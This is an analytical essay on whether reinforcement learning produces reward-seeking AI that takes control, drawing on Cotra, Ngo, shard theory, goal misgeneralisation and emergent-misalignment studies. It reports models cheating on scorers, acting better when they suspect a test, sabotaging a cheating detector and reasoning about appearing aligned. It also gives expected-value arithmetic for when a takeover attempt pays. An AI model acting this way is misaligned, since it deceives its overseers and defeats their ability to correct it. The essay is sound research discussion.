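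Turner's argument also depends on the training method. A note he added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which strengthen or weaken actions directly and do not plan with a learned model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to other researchers, reports that Gwern Branwen thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones.

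### Whether honesty has a head start

If the extra reward from pleasing graders is small, honesty might win for some other reason. The *Appendices* consider three suggestions.

One argument for expecting training to produce an honest system is that honesty is simpler. A liar has to keep track of both what is true and what they have said, which people find tiring. Cotra accepts that this simplicity might favor honesty if it earned almost as much reward as deception, but she expects it to earn significantly less. People are seldom in situations where lying benefits them greatly, and those who are, such as undercover agents, often manage to keep up the lie.

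Another argument against this outcome is that a model might learn honesty before it can cheat well. Adults teach children not to steal while the children are still too clumsy to get away with it, and most remain averse to theft once they could. A model that lost reward for crude tricks early in training might likewise keep a general aversion to tricks. Cotra replies that it could just as easily pick up some other early habit that happened to go with good scores, such as curiosity. An aversion to tricks would also have to survive a long period in which dropping it would earn more reward. The comparison with children is also weak, because a pretrained model may understand reward well enough to pursue it almost from the start.

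The remaining suggestion is that gradient descent has a record of working better than theory predicted. For example, very large networks often generalise well even though they have enough parameters to memorise their training data. The *Appendices* reply that generalising well here mostly means scoring highly, including in new situations. Cotra worries about cases where scoring highly differs from doing what people wanted, so a better optimiser doesn't help.

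Ivan Vendrov raised a more specific objection in a comment on Cotra's post. He argued that gradient descent changes a model in small steps and most abilities improve gradually, so a model's first attempts to manipulate people will be clumsy. If graders catch and penalise these attempts, training will steer the model away from manipulation and it will never become skilled at it.

The figures from the example show when this would work. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.2, a successful deception scores 0.9, and a deception that the grader catches scores −1. If the grader catches a fraction $c$ of attempts, deception earns

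$$0.9(1-c) - c = 0.9 - 1.9c$$

on average. This is less than 0.2 once $c$ exceeds about 37%, so a clumsy deceiver would lose reward by trying. If a caught deception merely scored 0, deceiving would pay until graders caught about 78% of attempts. Vendrov's argument therefore needs graders who are alert and willing to penalise heavily, at least early in training.

Adam Jermyn replied that gradual change can still be very steep, especially in models with memory, which do much of their learning between updates. Another commenter distinguished what a model can do from what it does. A model could learn psychology and persuasion from legitimate work, such as clearing up people's misunderstandings of science. It might repeatedly consider deceiving a grader and decide each time that it would probably get caught. Once it judged itself good enough to try, its first attempt would be skilled, and graders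 would never have had a clumsy attempt to punish.

That reply shows how a reward-seeking model could avoid Vendrov's trap, but it assumes that the model already seeks reward, as the commenter acknowledged, and doesn't explain how a model would come to do so. Pretraining partly explains this, since a model that begins with a good understanding of people may never go through a long clumsy stage.

### What would change Cotra's mind

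In 2022 Cotra said that arguments were more likely than experiments to change her mind, because the models of the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. She compared the problem to aliens who expect a human spaceship and experiment on mice to predict whether the humans will conquer them. A commenter complained that this reasoning was too far removed from experiment, but she replied that she thought most of the technical work needed to reduce the risk was empirical.

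The *Appendices* do describe a kind of evidence that would move her a lot:

1. Show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising red.
2. Choose a reward that favours using it, such as a reward for approaching red objects.
3. Predict that the trained model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approaching purple objects.
4. Show that the prediction was right.

She would want many such results across different fields. They would mean that researchers understand particular ways in which training misses reward the model could earn. Researchers could then argue that training will also miss the reward from playing the training game.

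In reply to a comment, she suggested a related experiment in which researchers would train a model to pursue red things and then reward it for pursuing blue ones. If the model kept pursuing red things, this would show that some motives are "sticky" and make it more plausible that a model could stay honest when dishonesty was rewarded. She doubted that sceptics would consider this a fair test of their position.

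Both proposals assume, absent evidence to the contrary, that training will find whatever reward is available. That seems reasonable when the opportunity comes up often, but less so when the model hardly ever tries the rewarded action. The arithmetic experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues gives the assumption mixed support, since reinforcement taught models to choose the better of two methods they knew, but not to discover one they lacked. That failure doesn't meet Cotra's conditions, because the models lacked the relevant ability. It does suggest that whether a model plays the training game depends heavily on what it knows before reinforcement starts.

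### Cheating in current models

By 2025 models were capable enough for researchers to look for exploitation directly. That June, METR reported on cheating by OpenAI's o3 in its tests. o3 cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts on a large set of software tasks, but in about 30% on a smaller set of machine-learning research tasks, apparently because it could see how METR scored its work on the smaller set. In one task, which asked for faster code, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it. When asked afterwards whether its solution matched what the user wanted, o3 replied that it didn't.

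A year later, cheating had become frequent enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. METR reported in June 2026 that its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, depended on how it scored the model's cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose, for example, that a model completes a task honestly in 50% of attempts, cheats in 20% and fails in 30%. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and about 63% if the evaluators exclude those attempts. Each choice gives a different time horizon.

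These results support the claim that capable models exploit flaws in their scoring, sometimes even when they can say that nobody wanted them to. They are weaker evidence about where the tendency comes from, because METR tested finished models rather than observing their training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with imperfect tests is the most likely source, but pretraining data also includes many accounts of people gaming tests. Whether this kind of cheating spreads to other misconduct is a separate question.

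They also leave open what the models were keeping track of. Several things that look like playing to a grader require quite different amounts of knowledge:

| Behaviour | What the model has to represent |
|---|---|
| Hedging an answer because hedged answers scored well in training | Nothing about the grader |
| Returning the expected answers for test cases it can see | How the test works |
| Adjusting an answer to suit the politics of whoever will read it | What the grader believes |
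| Following the rules only when it expects someone to check | What the grader believes, and when the grader is looking |

InstructGPT's habit of hedging belongs in the top row. Most of the cheating that METR found in 2025 fits the second row, because the model studied the scoring program, which any competent programmer could do without thinking about who wrote it. Cotra's argument depends on at least the third row, since her examples are about predicting people's errors.

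Some more recent behaviour may come closer. In August 2026 METR concluded that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident during an evaluation seemed to have been driven mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. That suggests more curiosity about scoring than a habit of hedging does, but wanting to understand a scoring program is not the same as wanting reward.

### Recognising a test

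The bottom row of the table depends on a model noticing when it is being checked. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, one of the few parts of situational awareness they have measured.

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while a small group of people scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chat.

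The question was explicit in that experiment, but in practice it matters more whether a model raises it unprompted and whether the answer changes its behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from one automated set of evaluations. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so its good behaviour in those tests depended partly on suspecting that it was being tested.

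Developers have since replaced both models, but even these results put language models well past where Cotra placed GPT-3 on her spectrum. They support step 2 of her argument but only weakly support step 4, because a model can recognise a test from its artificial style without knowing what the grader wants. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test may also have learned to do so from text about how people behave in exams, without any reward.

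Evaluation awareness does make premise 3 harder to test. To find out whether a model is honest only when watched, an experimenter has to create a situation in which the model believes nobody is watching, and this gets harder as models get better at spotting artificial situations.

### Different motives behind the same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research developed the behavioral selection model, a way of thinking about an AI model's possible motives when its behaviour in training doesn't reveal them. It treats training as a competition between *cognitive patterns*, meaning pieces of a model's internal processing that influence what it does. A pattern tends to survive if the actions it causes in training lead the training process to keep it. To predict what will drive a deployed model, one asks which patterns would do most to bring about their own survival.

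*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, describes three kinds of pattern that do well by this standard.

| Pattern | Why it scores well in training | What it might do in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It wants reward, or something closely tied to surviving training, for its own sake | Look for new and creative ways to get what it wants |
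| Schemer | It wants power over the long term for some other goal, and has to survive training to get it | Disable oversight, or influence how people train later models |
| Kludge | It pursues a collection of things that earned reward, such as passing visible tests and agreeing with users | Repeat familiar tricks, with little reason to attempt unprecedented ones |

In the 1,000-episode example, all three would exploit the 20 mistaken graders and score 0.998, so nobody could use the scores to tell them apart. The follow-up therefore warns against inferring a motive from reward hacking. A model that cheats on software tests may want reward, may want long-term power, or may simply have a habit of getting tests to pass.

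This fits Cotra's reply to Turner that many different psychologies could get through the same filter. It also shows how much premise 3 depends on the word "knowingly". Fitness-seekers and schemers work out what will be rewarded and do it, while a kludge doesn't have to understand the grader. The cheating METR found in 2025 is about what one would expect from a kludge, but reward-seeking would explain it equally well.

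The selection model has its own limits. The three patterns behave identically only if a single way of acting scores best and training finds it. A real training run may stop well short of that, as the 20 episodes in the example illustrate. The follow-up also says that the model leaves out a system's reflection on its own motives, which might be the main influence on them. Culture, as well as natural selection, strongly shapes people's motives, and AI systems that remember more and communicate with one another might similarly change after training ends.

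One way to separate the patterns would be to change the grader but keep the task the same. Suppose Alex has learned to agree with conservative graders, and a few incidental details in a new task suggest that a liberal will read its answer. A kludge tuned to the old graders should keep agreeing with conservatives, while a system that models its grader should switch to agreeing with liberals without further training. This test would not distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, because both want the grader's approval as long as the grader controls what happens to them.

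## Whether training on many tasks produces broad goals or narrow habits

Premise 4 is that reinforcement learning on many tasks will produce goals that apply across tasks and over long periods. The main alternative is that it will produce a large collection of *task-bound heuristics*, learned habits that work in certain kinds of task and that only those tasks trigger. A model with such habits could work out exactly what its grader rewards without having any goals beyond its current task. It might cheat on tests and flatter reviewers, but it would have little reason to seize a data centre.

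### What makes a goal broad

In a later revision of his paper, Ngo and two co-authors define *broadly scoped goals* as goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. These properties don't have to come together. Consider a model that a developer has trained to repair programs such as the averaging function:

| Dimension | Narrow version | Broad version |
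|---|---|---|
| Across tasks | It tries to make tests pass, but only when it writes code | It looks for whatever earns the score in any task, from proofs to business advice |
| Across time | It is indifferent to what happens after the attempt ends | It wants its programs to keep passing next year, and acts now to make sure they do |
| Beyond the training setting | With real customers, it repeats the moves that worked in training | With real customers, it finds new ways to reach the same outcome |

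Takeover mostly requires a goal that extends beyond the current episode. A system that aims for the highest score in every episode, whatever the task, has a goal that is very broad across tasks. But if that goal doesn't include scores in later episodes, the system has no reason to use the current one to prepare for them.

Habits and general traits are also easy to mistake for goals. Ngo defines a model as planning towards a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Such a model should look for another route to the outcome if its usual one is blocked, whereas a habit will tend to misfire when circumstances change. General traits, such as carelessness or dishonesty, fall in between, since they can show up in many tasks without aiming at any particular outcome.

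### Why varied tasks might favour goals

Cotra argues that memorised rules are less likely to cover a varied curriculum than a narrow one. If Alex only ever repaired short programs, a few rules might earn it nearly all the available reward. The *Appendices* consider a much more varied curriculum with many tricky episodes, such as one in which Alex talks to a Democrat but a Republican grades its answers. On such a curriculum, Alex would probably do better by working out how to get the most reward in each episode than by following simple rules, and this advantage would grow as more of the situations were unlike any it had met before.

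To see how this works, suppose that a fraction $f$ of episodes are unfamiliar, and that in those episodes thinking about the reward earns $d$ more than following rules. Suppose thinking also costs $c$ in every episode, because Magma gives less reward for slow answers. The average gain from always thinking about the reward is

$$f d - c.$$

If $d$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 0.01, thinking gives a net benefit when more than 2.5% of episodes are unfamiliar. The net effect is a loss of 0.006 per episode when 1% are unfamiliar and a gain of 0.11 when 30% are.

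But a model could do better still by relying on habit and thinking about the reward only when an episode looked unfamiliar. So varied training is a good reason to expect that a model will learn to reason about reward, but a weaker reason to expect that this reasoning will govern everything it does.

Some researchers hoped that varied training would make models safer. The *Appendices* describe an agent that learned to collect a gem in a maze, where the gem was always yellow. Later, given a choice between a gem and some other yellow object, it went for the yellow object. Training with gems of many colours would probably have prevented this. Cotra accepts that variety can remove such accidental goals, but she doesn't think it would make Alex forget that it is a model in training, because every episode still rewards a high score, even if details like the gem's colour vary.

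This is a good argument that training on many tasks produces goals that apply across tasks, but it gives little reason to expect goals that extend beyond the current episode. A model that tries to score well in each episode is still aiming only at that episode's score, however many kinds of episode it trains on.

Ngo expects broad goals to arise mostly because models increasingly generalise beyond their fine-tuning data, so his argument doesn't require them to care about reward. He thinks they generalise by learning high-level concepts. InstructGPT's ability to follow French instructions suggests to him that it had learned some representation of obedience that works in several languages. A more advanced system might similarly apply a goal of following instructions to jobs much longer or more ambitious than any in its training.

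He adds that unrestricted goals may be simpler for a network to represent, and that training may favour simpler goals. "Follow instructions" is a shorter description than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions up to a particular time step". The argument seems plausible for languages, because a model that can process French would need an extra rule to ignore French instructions. It is less convincing for time, because a model that has never represented what happens after an episode doesn't need a rule to exclude it from its goal.

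Ngo's main analogy is with people, who grow up wanting the approval of those around them. Many go on to seek the approval of strangers across the world, or even of later generations, by methods their upbringing didn't prepare them for, such as social media. People also sometimes pursue aims that will take centuries, although their brains learn for only decades. The analogy shows that short training can produce long-term goals, but not how often this will happen, and plenty of people are content with the approval of their friends.

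Two more of his arguments concern effects that outlast an episode. The first is that a model's answers can change what people believe, and those beliefs then influence the data and rewards in later training. Training may therefore strengthen behaviour that works through such effects, even if nobody intended it to. The second, which comes from Yudkowsky, is that an agent almost certain it has achieved its goal can still raise the probability a little, so it may make ever larger plans to do so, much like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. This argument assumes that capable systems come to behave like consistent maximisers of expected value. People who expect narrow habits deny something close to this.

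Models would most directly develop long-term goals through training on long-term work, such as scientific research or running an organisation. Ngo notes that it might be impractical to let models attempt this work in the real world during training, because a half-trained system could do real damage. Developers might avoid this problem by training on recordings of people's behaviour, or by giving broad instructions in ordinary language.

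### Shard theory

The best-known argument for something more like habits comes from a theory of human values that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022. They hold that human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or *shards*, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), CHAI's short summary of their essay. For example, if seeing a friend smile activates the reward centre in someone's brain, the brain strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to this, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time this creates a friendship shard, which influences the person's decisions in situations that activate it.

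In Pope and Turner's account, several shards can be active at once and push a person toward different plans, without all serving a single goal. For example, a friendship shard might push someone toward going to a party while another shard pushes them toward finishing some work.

If Alex developed this way, it might have separate shards for getting tests to pass, pleasing reviewers and writing tidy code, each active in the contexts where training had strengthened it. This fits Turner's objection that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it but does not necessarily become the model's goal.

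In shard theory, a shard can be as narrow as a habit or as broad as a lifelong commitment. Friendship, for example, can lead people to make plans that last for years, or to cross a continent in ways they have never travelled before. The theory therefore doesn't imply that trained models are harmless bundles of reflexes. But it is limited as evidence about premise 4, because it gives no way to predict how wide a range of situations will activate a shard or how far ahead the resulting plans will extend.

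Cotra wrote in a footnote to the *Appendices* that stronger arguments that Alex would "generalize habits" rather than "generalize goals" are among the things that would change her mind. In reply to a comment, she said that a model would probably start as a collection of heuristics. She expected training to begin pushing it to pursue reward directly around the time it could reason about doing so, with anything like one simple objective probably coming later still. She thought even the first transformative systems would have a messy psychology and would not look like clean maximisers.

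The disagreement is mostly about whether a collection of habits gives way to something more unified as a model becomes more capable. Cotra thinks it would, because motives sometimes conflict and training favours whichever is the more reliable guide to the final reward. A drive to be helpful should then lose to a drive to score well wherever the two conflict. The commenter who wondered whether reward-seeking would displace a model's existing habits cited research suggesting that a network that already does well may not switch to a better rule, even a simpler one. But the commenter also mentioned *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly finds the general rule after much more training, as evidence on the other side.

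### Rewards that change later

The case that training produces broad goals is weakest for goals that extend far into the future. Alex is trained only on reward received before the episode ends, and in Cotra's sketch of its design, it starts each episode with an empty memory. But episodes can be very long. Cotra imagines some that take millions of steps, in which Alex notices an odd phenomenon, tests explanations and writes a paper. A model trained on such episodes would need to plan over the length of a research project, though it would have no obvious reason to care about anything afterwards.

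Peter McCluskey, commenting on Cotra's post, argued that Alex would probably be short-sighted, because it is easier to train a model on near-term results than on the distant future, and a company racing its rivals would prioritize training it could finish quickly. He guessed that Alex would care less about the future than the people running Magma did.

Cotra replied that Magma could train Alex quickly and still reward long-term thinking by revising its rewards later. Even if an episode lasted only an hour, the company could immediately give Alex its best guess at the right reward, then edit it as more information came in. She thought this was natural because it would make Alex better at long-range planning and more likely to pass safety tests.

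In her supply chain example, Alex can either sell Magma's spare stock, which saves money immediately, or keep it in reserve. Six months later there is a shortage, and the evaluators revise their scores.

| Action | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the spare stock | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Keep a reserve | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the evaluators revise a fraction $q$ of such cases and training uses the final figures, selling earns an average reward of $1 - 0.8q$ and keeping a reserve earns $0.6 + 0.3q$. Once $q$ exceeds about 36%, Alex earns more on average by keeping a reserve, even though the initial reward is lower.

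The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that these revisions undermine *myopia*, or caring only about the near term, which would otherwise make a system safer. If someone can edit an old reward, even a system doing a short task has a reason to consider who will control the records later. It might also consider the risk that other systems would seize power without its help and lower its past scores to punish it. McCluskey asked whether Cotra's method would make Alex care about outcomes months ahead, and said caring that far ahead seemed fairly close to what a major danger would require.

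The mechanism is sound, but it doesn't necessarily create a long-term goal. Training on the revised scores makes Alex more likely to keep a reserve. It might do so because it is considering how its record will look in six months, or out of habit. Cotra expected such revisions to make a model care somewhat more about long-run reward, or about something that depends on it. But a habit would earn the same reward as long as the same kinds of decisions came up. Cotra's earlier point about variety applies here too, since a habit would be less likely to be enough if the delayed consequences were different every time.

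How much the mechanism matters also depends on where the reward comes from. People who evaluate business advice often learn later that they were wrong, whereas a program that checks a sum produces a final result at once, and developers have little reason to revise it unless they find a flaw in the program. Developers increasingly use such checks, which favours McCluskey's side of the argument, at least for tasks where the checks work well.

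Another reason to worry about long-term goals, according to Ngo, is that training may be bad at removing them. A model that pursues an unwanted short-term goal during training will lose reward, and training will change it. But if its goal is long-term, the model may behave well during training, like the schemers described earlier, and so avoid correction. Long-term goals could therefore persist once a model has them, but this doesn't explain how a model would acquire them.

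### When training leaves the goal ambiguous

Researchers have studied small agents that learned to pursue something other than what their designers intended. They use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent in a new setting competently pursues the wrong thing, as opposed to ordinary failure, where it becomes incompetent.

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many computer-generated game levels. In one game, CoinRun, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the far right, skilfully avoiding obstacles. During training, going to the end of the level had earned the same reward as going for the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a few percent of the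 training levels made the failure much rarer.

In another of their games, agents earned reward by opening boxes, and each box needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agents still collected many keys they couldn't use.

Neither agent necessarily had a goal. Running right and jumping over obstacles could be a fairly simple habit, as could moving towards anything that looks like a key. The behaviour looks purposeful partly because the levels vary so much, but the agents had practised on many similar levels.

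In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a group that included Turner looked inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. The group found that the network pursued several goals depending on context, sometimes heading for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. They also found eleven internal channels that tracked where the cheese was, and they could partly control where the agent went by editing these channels.

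This is better evidence of a goal than the agent's behaviour alone, because changing the represented location of the target changed the route. It also fits shard theory quite well, since the network had more than one target and the situation influenced which one it followed. But a mouse that seeks both cheese and corners is still very narrow on every dimension in the first table, with goals that apply to one kind of maze and last for one episode.

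*Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues, 2022) collected a wider range of examples. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward. An agent pursuing reward should have responded to the losses by trying something else, so this one had apparently learned to follow its partner.

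In another of their examples, an agent could collect apples for reward, or shields to protect itself from monsters. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always present and shields nearly always useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent eventually got rid of the monsters but kept collecting shields. It was still pursuing a means well beyond the length of its training episodes, after the reason for it had gone.

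Continued training can correct such mistakes, but not always in time. Ngo cites an agent in Shah and colleagues' work that learned to chop trees, which grew back only if it left some standing. It chopped them all down before it learned to spare any.

Shah and colleagues also speculate about why InstructGPT gave competent answers to questions its developers hadn't wanted it to answer, such as how to commit a crime. They suggest that it had learned to be informative in general, when OpenAI wanted it to be informative and harmless. If so, what it learned applied to a wide range of tasks. It might have been a goal, but a general tendency to answer questions would produce the same transcripts.

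### Agents trained on millions of tasks

The game agents had each trained on a single kind of task, so they are a poor test of Cotra's claim about variety. DeepMind came much closer to testing it with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment in which a program can generate an enormous range of games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps of reinforcement learning on 3.4 million tasks, counting each combination of game, world and other players as a separate task.

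These agents dealt sensibly with games they hadn't trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When an agent hadn't learned how to reach its goal, it tended to experiment by moving objects around until it reached a state that satisfied the goal, and then stay in that state. DeepMind described these behaviours as general heuristics rather than optimal strategies for a particular task. With about 30 minutes of further training, the agents could master some complex new games that agents trained from scratch could not learn.

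In 2023 DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* introduced AdA, short for "adaptive agent", which trained in a new version of XLand that could generate more than $10^{40}$ tasks. Many tasks had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent had several attempts at each task to discover the rules, and it kept its memory between attempts. It learned to explore first and then use what it had found, and it adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did.

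AdA supports Cotra's claim that training on varied tasks keeps an agent from relying on memorised rules. An agent can't have a separate rule for each of $10^{40}$ tasks, and AdA learned a way of finding out what works, without any pretraining on text. It also shows that training over several attempts can teach an agent to accept a poor result now for a better one later, because exploring in an early attempt improves the results of later ones.

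AdA, however, learned to pursue whatever goal it is given at the start of a task, for as long as the task lasts, which is different from having a broad goal of its own. The next task may have the opposite goal. This behavior holds across a very broad range of tasks, including new ones of the same general kind, but nothing in the experiments suggests that an agent preferred one state of the world to another once a task was over. The result is much what Magma would hope for. It shows that highly general planning ability doesn't require a persistent goal, at least when the developer specifies the goal clearly and automatically checks whether the agent has achieved it.

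### When cheating spreads

Studies of language models in 2025 found a different kind of breadth, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make a model behave badly in unrelated tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment* in a paper of that name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then answered a selected set of unrelated questions in harmful or hostile ways about 20% of the time, for instance by saying that AI should enslave people. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, the model still learned to write it, but the wider misbehaviour didn't appear.

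That control matters because both versions practised the same skill. What the model generalised seems to have depended on what writing the code implied about the writer. On the simulator view, a model that often slips flaws into people's programs without warning becomes more likely to play a character who would do that, and such characters also say nasty things.

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor, James Chua and colleagues, tested whether harmless cheating could have the same effect. They collected more than a thousand examples of models exploiting weak scoring methods on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and fine-tuned several models on them. The models then exploited scoring in new settings and, given a choice of graders, tended to choose less knowledgeable ones. One model, GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being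 shut down, although the training examples contained nothing like that.

The preference for ignorant graders is the most interesting result for premise 4, because a habit of stuffing a poem with words that a scoring program counts wouldn't explain it. The models seem to have learned something more like "score well by whatever means", which also applies to new kinds of decisions. But Taylor and colleagues used imitation, not reinforcement learning, so their results show what a model may infer from examples of cheating, not that reward would teach it to cheat.

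Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research supplied that missing step in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They first told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either by training it on documents that described them or by describing them in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its models, choosing tasks they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point in training it scored worse on every measure of misalignment they used.

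In one test, the researchers asked the model to work on their project's code, which included a tool for detecting this kind of cheating. The model tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, about half its responses included private reasoning about how to appear aligned while having different goals.

This is the closest experiment so far to the process that Cotra described, and it shows that reinforcement learning on a narrow set of tasks can change a model's conduct far outside them. It is less clear whether the model acquired a goal. Sabotaging a cheating detector was a new action that training had never rewarded, and one would expect it from a system that wants to go on cheating. But one would also expect it from a model that has come to play an untrustworthy AI character, since such characters commit sabotage in stories. The model's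 stated goals tended to be lurid, and they fit the character better than they fit anything the training had rewarded.

The changes that reduced the spread favour the second explanation. The most striking was *inoculation prompting*, which added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the rewarded actions were much the same with or without that line. If reward for cheating had by itself created a goal of getting reward by any means, permission to cheat should not have made so much difference.

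*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly identified, in OpenAI's own models, a pattern of internal activity that is associated with toxic characters and became stronger in models with emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. This suggests that such a trait can be removed as easily as it is acquired, at least when the developer knows it is there.

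MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary feedback training on conversations, after which the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This fits shard theory, in which different tendencies are active in different settings, better than it fits a single goal that either survives training or doesn't. But a strategic model might also behave well only where it expected people to check, so the result doesn't rule out a single goal. Training on a more varied set of situations removed much more of the misbehaviour, which suggests that variety can broaden good behaviour as well as bad.

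## Whether takeover follows when no special precautions are taken

A model with broad, unintended goals is dangerous only if it acts on them and nobody stops it. Premise 5 is that ordinary safety work would leave such goals in place, and that they would eventually lead a capable model to take control after its release.

### From the laboratory to deployment

Cotra worries about where a model's strategy of flattering its graders would lead once Magma could no longer understand what the model was doing. She does not regard the flattery itself as an imminent danger, since students, advertisers and politicians do much the same and most people wouldn't call that an existential threat.

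In Ajeya Cotra's story, people lose the ability to follow what Alex is doing soon after deployment, because each copy can read thousands of pages in a few minutes and the copies keep improving the chips and software they run on. A Magma researcher observing the data centre would be like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. Nobody could judge even a single decision, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter.

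Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change a *distribution shift*, meaning that a model faces situations systematically different from those it trained on. The usual worry is that the model will become less competent, as when an image classifier trained on well-lit photographs fails on dark ones. The danger with Alex is that it will stay competent. It has learned to find whatever earns the most reward in each new situation, and a takeover attempt would be a successful use of that skill. Larger models with broader training usually handle distribution shift better, so Cotra expects this risk to grow with scale, whereas problems like racist language tend to shrink.

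### What a reward-seeker would gain

People can't give Alex the highest possible reward all the time, because training works only if better results earn more than worse ones. If Alex controlled its own reward, it could give itself the maximum permanently. Cotra argues that at some point the copies of Alex would have a high enough chance of taking control to make an attempt worthwhile.

A small calculation shows what this depends on. Let the maximum reward be 1. Suppose Alex expects an average of $r$ while people are in charge and $f$ after a failed attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it pays on average when

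$$p + (1-p)f > r, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{r-f}{1-f}.$$

If $r$ is 0.9 and failure gives no reward, Alex needs a 90% chance of success. If failure gives a reward of −9, Alex needs a 99% chance. No finite penalty raises the threshold to 100%, so a system whose odds keep improving will eventually exceed it.

Takeover also has to benefit Alex enough to be worth attempting. If Alex's goal ends with the current episode, control brings it at most a slightly higher reward for the rest of that episode, and the attempt might outlast the episode. The doubts about premise 4 therefore apply here too. Cotra acknowledges that "maximising reward" becomes ambiguous after deployment, because Alex might care about the number Magma records, the scores people choose to enter, or whether people believe it is doing well. She expects that taking control would eventually serve most of these aims better, though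 some would be harder to satisfy than others.

### Systems with other aims

Cotra thinks it very plausible that Alex would not be seeking reward by this stage. It might instead have a mixture of drives that grew out of its training, much as people's drives grew out of evolution. Magma would then be acting as if it ruled an advanced alien species, deciding which members to keep running and using reward to change the minds of the rest. She argues that such a species would probably get more of whatever it wanted without Magma in charge.

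The main exception is a system that wants to help people. Cotra thinks this goal is possible, and perhaps more likely than an arbitrary one like making paperclips, because helpfulness would have earned reward early in training. But so would many other drives, such as curiosity, and if playing the training game earns the most reward, training does not particularly favour keeping helpfulness. This argument depends on premise 3, because when graders are nearly always right, helpfulness earns close to the maximum reward and training is much less likely to favour anything else.

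Some people hope that moral restraint would stop Alex from taking over, since few ambitious people steal or kill to get what they want. Cotra replies that a person needn't be a psychopath to rebel against a group that has near-absolute power over them and doesn't share their values. She grants that Alex might have scruples and try to limit the harm of its takeover, but compares Alex leaving humans fully in control to Stockholm syndrome.

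That comparison assumes Alex has interests that human control would frustrate. AdA, DeepMind's adaptive agent, pursued whatever goal it was given at the start of a task and showed no sign of having any goal after the task ended. A far more capable system of the same kind might have no reason to rebel.

Cotra used "takeover" to mean whatever the systems did to make sure that people couldn't regain control. She was not at all confident that they would go on to kill everyone, and thought the violence might be on the scale of past conquests by more technologically advanced societies. A commenter, Ben Pace, thought survivors would remain a threat because they might build a rival system. Shulman replied that policing the survivors would take a tiny portion of the Solar System's resources. Another commenter asked why a vastly superior system would bother to take over from people. Cotra answered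 that the conflict would come before the systems were that far ahead, while people could still destroy the data centres.

### Six ordinary safety measures

Magma is careful about safety in the everyday sense, and Cotra expects its measures to eliminate most prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm and accidental deletion of codebases. A company that cared a great deal about safety but never thought about takeover would think it was acting responsibly by releasing Alex. But Cotra claims that each measure changes which behaviour earns the most reward, while training keeps pushing Alex to find that behaviour.

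Magma could begin with better graders. In one arrangement described in the *Appendices*, Alex talks to people who believe the Earth is flat while people who know better mark its honesty. In a longer chain, Alex would talk to third-graders while sixth-graders marked it, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders marked it, and so on, in the hope that it would learn always to be honest. Cotra thinks this would stop some kinds of deception. But Alex would know that the chain ends with the best-informed people Magma can hire, and it could treat every answer as if they were marking it and still gain by exploiting their mistakes.

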